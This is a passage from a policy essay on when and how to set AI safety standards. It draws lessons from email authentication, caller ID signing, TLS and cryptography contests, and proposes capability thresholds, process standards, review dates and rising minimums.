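Advocates of waiting include YouTube, which refused in 2007 to join an industry agreement on filtering because the field needed room to experiment, and the EU legislators who postponed the high-risk duties until standards could be ready. The engineer Bell states the argument as a rule: "You get no product, technology, or standard before its time." Bell's examples include the people who promoted standards for object-oriented programming in 1990, ahead of the technology. Aaron Falk compared the dangers of rushed and slow standards in *Timeliness, Effectiveness, Quality and the IETF*, slides for an IETF meeting. Rushed standards tend to leave out things like security, and without working software their faults stay hidden. Slow ones lose out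 to other standards bodies, or to unfinished drafts that people implement anyway. Falk concluded that "Too fast is probably worse than too slow."

The argument for waiting is largely right that AI measurement is immature. METR says it cannot estimate which tasks models complete 99% of the time, and a safety standard would usually need that sort of reliability. The email engineers of 2004 had the same problem, with too little field data to choose between their designs. NIST's cryptographers also started with untested designs, but they published every one and invited people to break it, and two attractive candidates failed under attack before anything depended on them. After 2004 the email engineers instead left their competing schemes to run as experiments, and SPF took ten years to become a standard. Immature measurement is a good reason to begin with open testing rather than to put off work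 on AI standards.

Early rules have sometimes set the wrong requirements. California's law on AI-generated media requires more durable disclosures than current watermarks can provide, and the existing international standard on AI management did not match what the AI Act required. Still, how much harm a wrong choice does depends heavily on how the standard is built. Engineers were able to replace Netscape's original encryption protocol with TLS without switching every browser and server at once, because a browser and a server start each connection by agreeing on which version to use.

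A regulator's patience also affects which standard it should support. In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer modelled two competing standards with network effects. They found that a very impatient policymaker does best to back the leading standard, and a very patient one the standard that is behind. They also found that under some conditions it is better to delay intervening. A government under pressure to show results on AI will therefore lean towards whatever the largest developers already do, and should be aware of this.

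Good evidence supports the fear of empty compliance. A fifth of DMARC publishers ask for no action and receive no reports, and some phone carriers give their top rating to calls from invalid numbers. Bell describes how SQL, a database language, and POSIX, a standard for operating systems, became "meaningless check-box requirements" because nobody tested whether products worked together. Network protocols avoided this problem because a faulty one fails to connect.

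Safety standards get no such help, since an unsafe model can work well for its user. Waiting would not fix this. DMARC came three decades after the email protocol, and caller ID signing came long after spoofing was common, yet compliance with both became a formality for many because the rules required a record or a signature but no check of the result.

### What carries over to AI and what does not

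In one respect AI is easier to govern than email was, because a few developers serve a large share of users from their own computers and can change a model for everyone at once, as Cloudflare did with key exchange. A safety rule for the largest AI developers could therefore take effect quickly. In Parson's survey, nuclear power and civil aviation are among the better-managed risks. Their dangers are hard to calculate, but they are concentrated in relatively few facilities or standardised designs, and the competent organisations that run them can build in several layers of protection.

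Collingridge would have been less comfortable with this concentration. Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured systems made of many small units because they leave people more options than dependence on a few very large ones. When one developer's safeguard fails, it fails for all of that developer's users at once. Fast correction and a wide choice of alternatives are both useful, but a concentrated industry mainly offers fast correction.

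Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy privately, and the developer cannot update it or take it back. Parson raised a similar problem with gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. When capabilities spread so widely, Parson saw two options: intervene earlier in research and development, or "give up, ride the wave". For open models, the first option implies testing before release. After release, rules can still cover the websites that host the files, as California's will from 2027, but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

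Competition between states makes this harder. A government that imposes a costly standard may fear that developers elsewhere will pull ahead, and a strict rule in one country does not stop its residents from downloading a model published in another. Caller ID has a milder version of this problem, because American carriers can vouch only weakly for calls from abroad. But browsers worldwide use the standards that came out of NIST's cryptography contest, because entrants from any country could attack the designs and there was little to gain by using a weaker one. Countries seem much more likely to agree on test methods than on limits.

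Finally, email is still recognisably the system of 1982, while "AI" covers products that have little in common and change within months. Parson calls artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology "weakly defined" technologies. Using a single name for so many activities encourages rules that cover too much, too little or both. Parson's example is the clumsy legislative bans on cloning and stem-cell research, which researchers easily got around as their methods advanced. A chatbot standard written in 2023 would similarly have done little to cover agents that spend money.

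### Four ways to act before the answer is known

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, which lowers W in the formula. For uncertain markets, Gaynor and Bradner (2001), in *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, similarly recommend introducing a standard in stages and building it from modules, so that people can replace one part without disturbing the others. In web encryption, for example, browsers could change the key exchange while leaving certificates alone. If the two had been inseparable, the new key exchange would still be on hold until the new certificates were ready.

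Four designs for AI rules are meant to capture the same advantage. One is to make *a duty start when a model reaches a measured capability*, as several developers already promise in their own frameworks. The rule can be written before anyone knows when it will apply. The condition must be clear, as the telephone case shows. Congress exempted older networks from caller ID signing until a workable method was "reasonably available", and more than six years later the FCC had still not settled that it was. A stated number and a named judge of whether it had been met would have prevented much of that delay. Google's rules for senders of more than 5,000 messages a day had both, and they worked. But capabilities are much harder to measure than message counts, and a developer that tests its own models has an interest in staying below the threshold.

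*Process standards* specify how an organisation must work but not which technical method it must use, so they go out of date slowly. They could have prevented some of the false ratings on phone calls. For example, Lingo Telecom's customer only had to certify that it had the right to use the numbers shown on the fake Biden calls. A rule requiring the carrier to check such claims and keep the evidence would have been useful with any signing technology. But a vendor could faithfully follow a process standard, such as Europe's new quality management standard, and still sell a bad product, so process standards also need at least one test of results.

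*A code with fixed review dates* addresses known mistakes that would otherwise go uncorrected. DMARC's faulty percentage setting and sparse deployment advice remained for eleven years. A compulsory review after two years would probably have fixed both, though not the conflict with mailing lists. AI codes would need more frequent reviews. At METR's reported pace, the length of task that models can complete grows about threefold in six months and about 100-fold in two years, so most tests would no longer be informative by the time of a two-year review.

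The remaining design is *a minimum that rises on a published schedule*. It addresses the plateau at "p=none" better than anything else in the record. The US government's 2017 order set a date for moving on to "reject", whereas the mailbox companies' rules had no second step. An AI schedule could require developers to publish their test results in the first year, let outsiders repeat the tests in the second, and meet a minimum score in the third. Everyone would know early that the requirements would tighten, and drafters would have two years to decide the minimum score.

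Regulators can change a schedule's dates after setting them, as the EU has already done once. Exemptions for existing products weaken a schedule just as much. If requirements rose in steps and each step came with a grace period like the AI Act's, vendors would have a reason to launch products just before each step.
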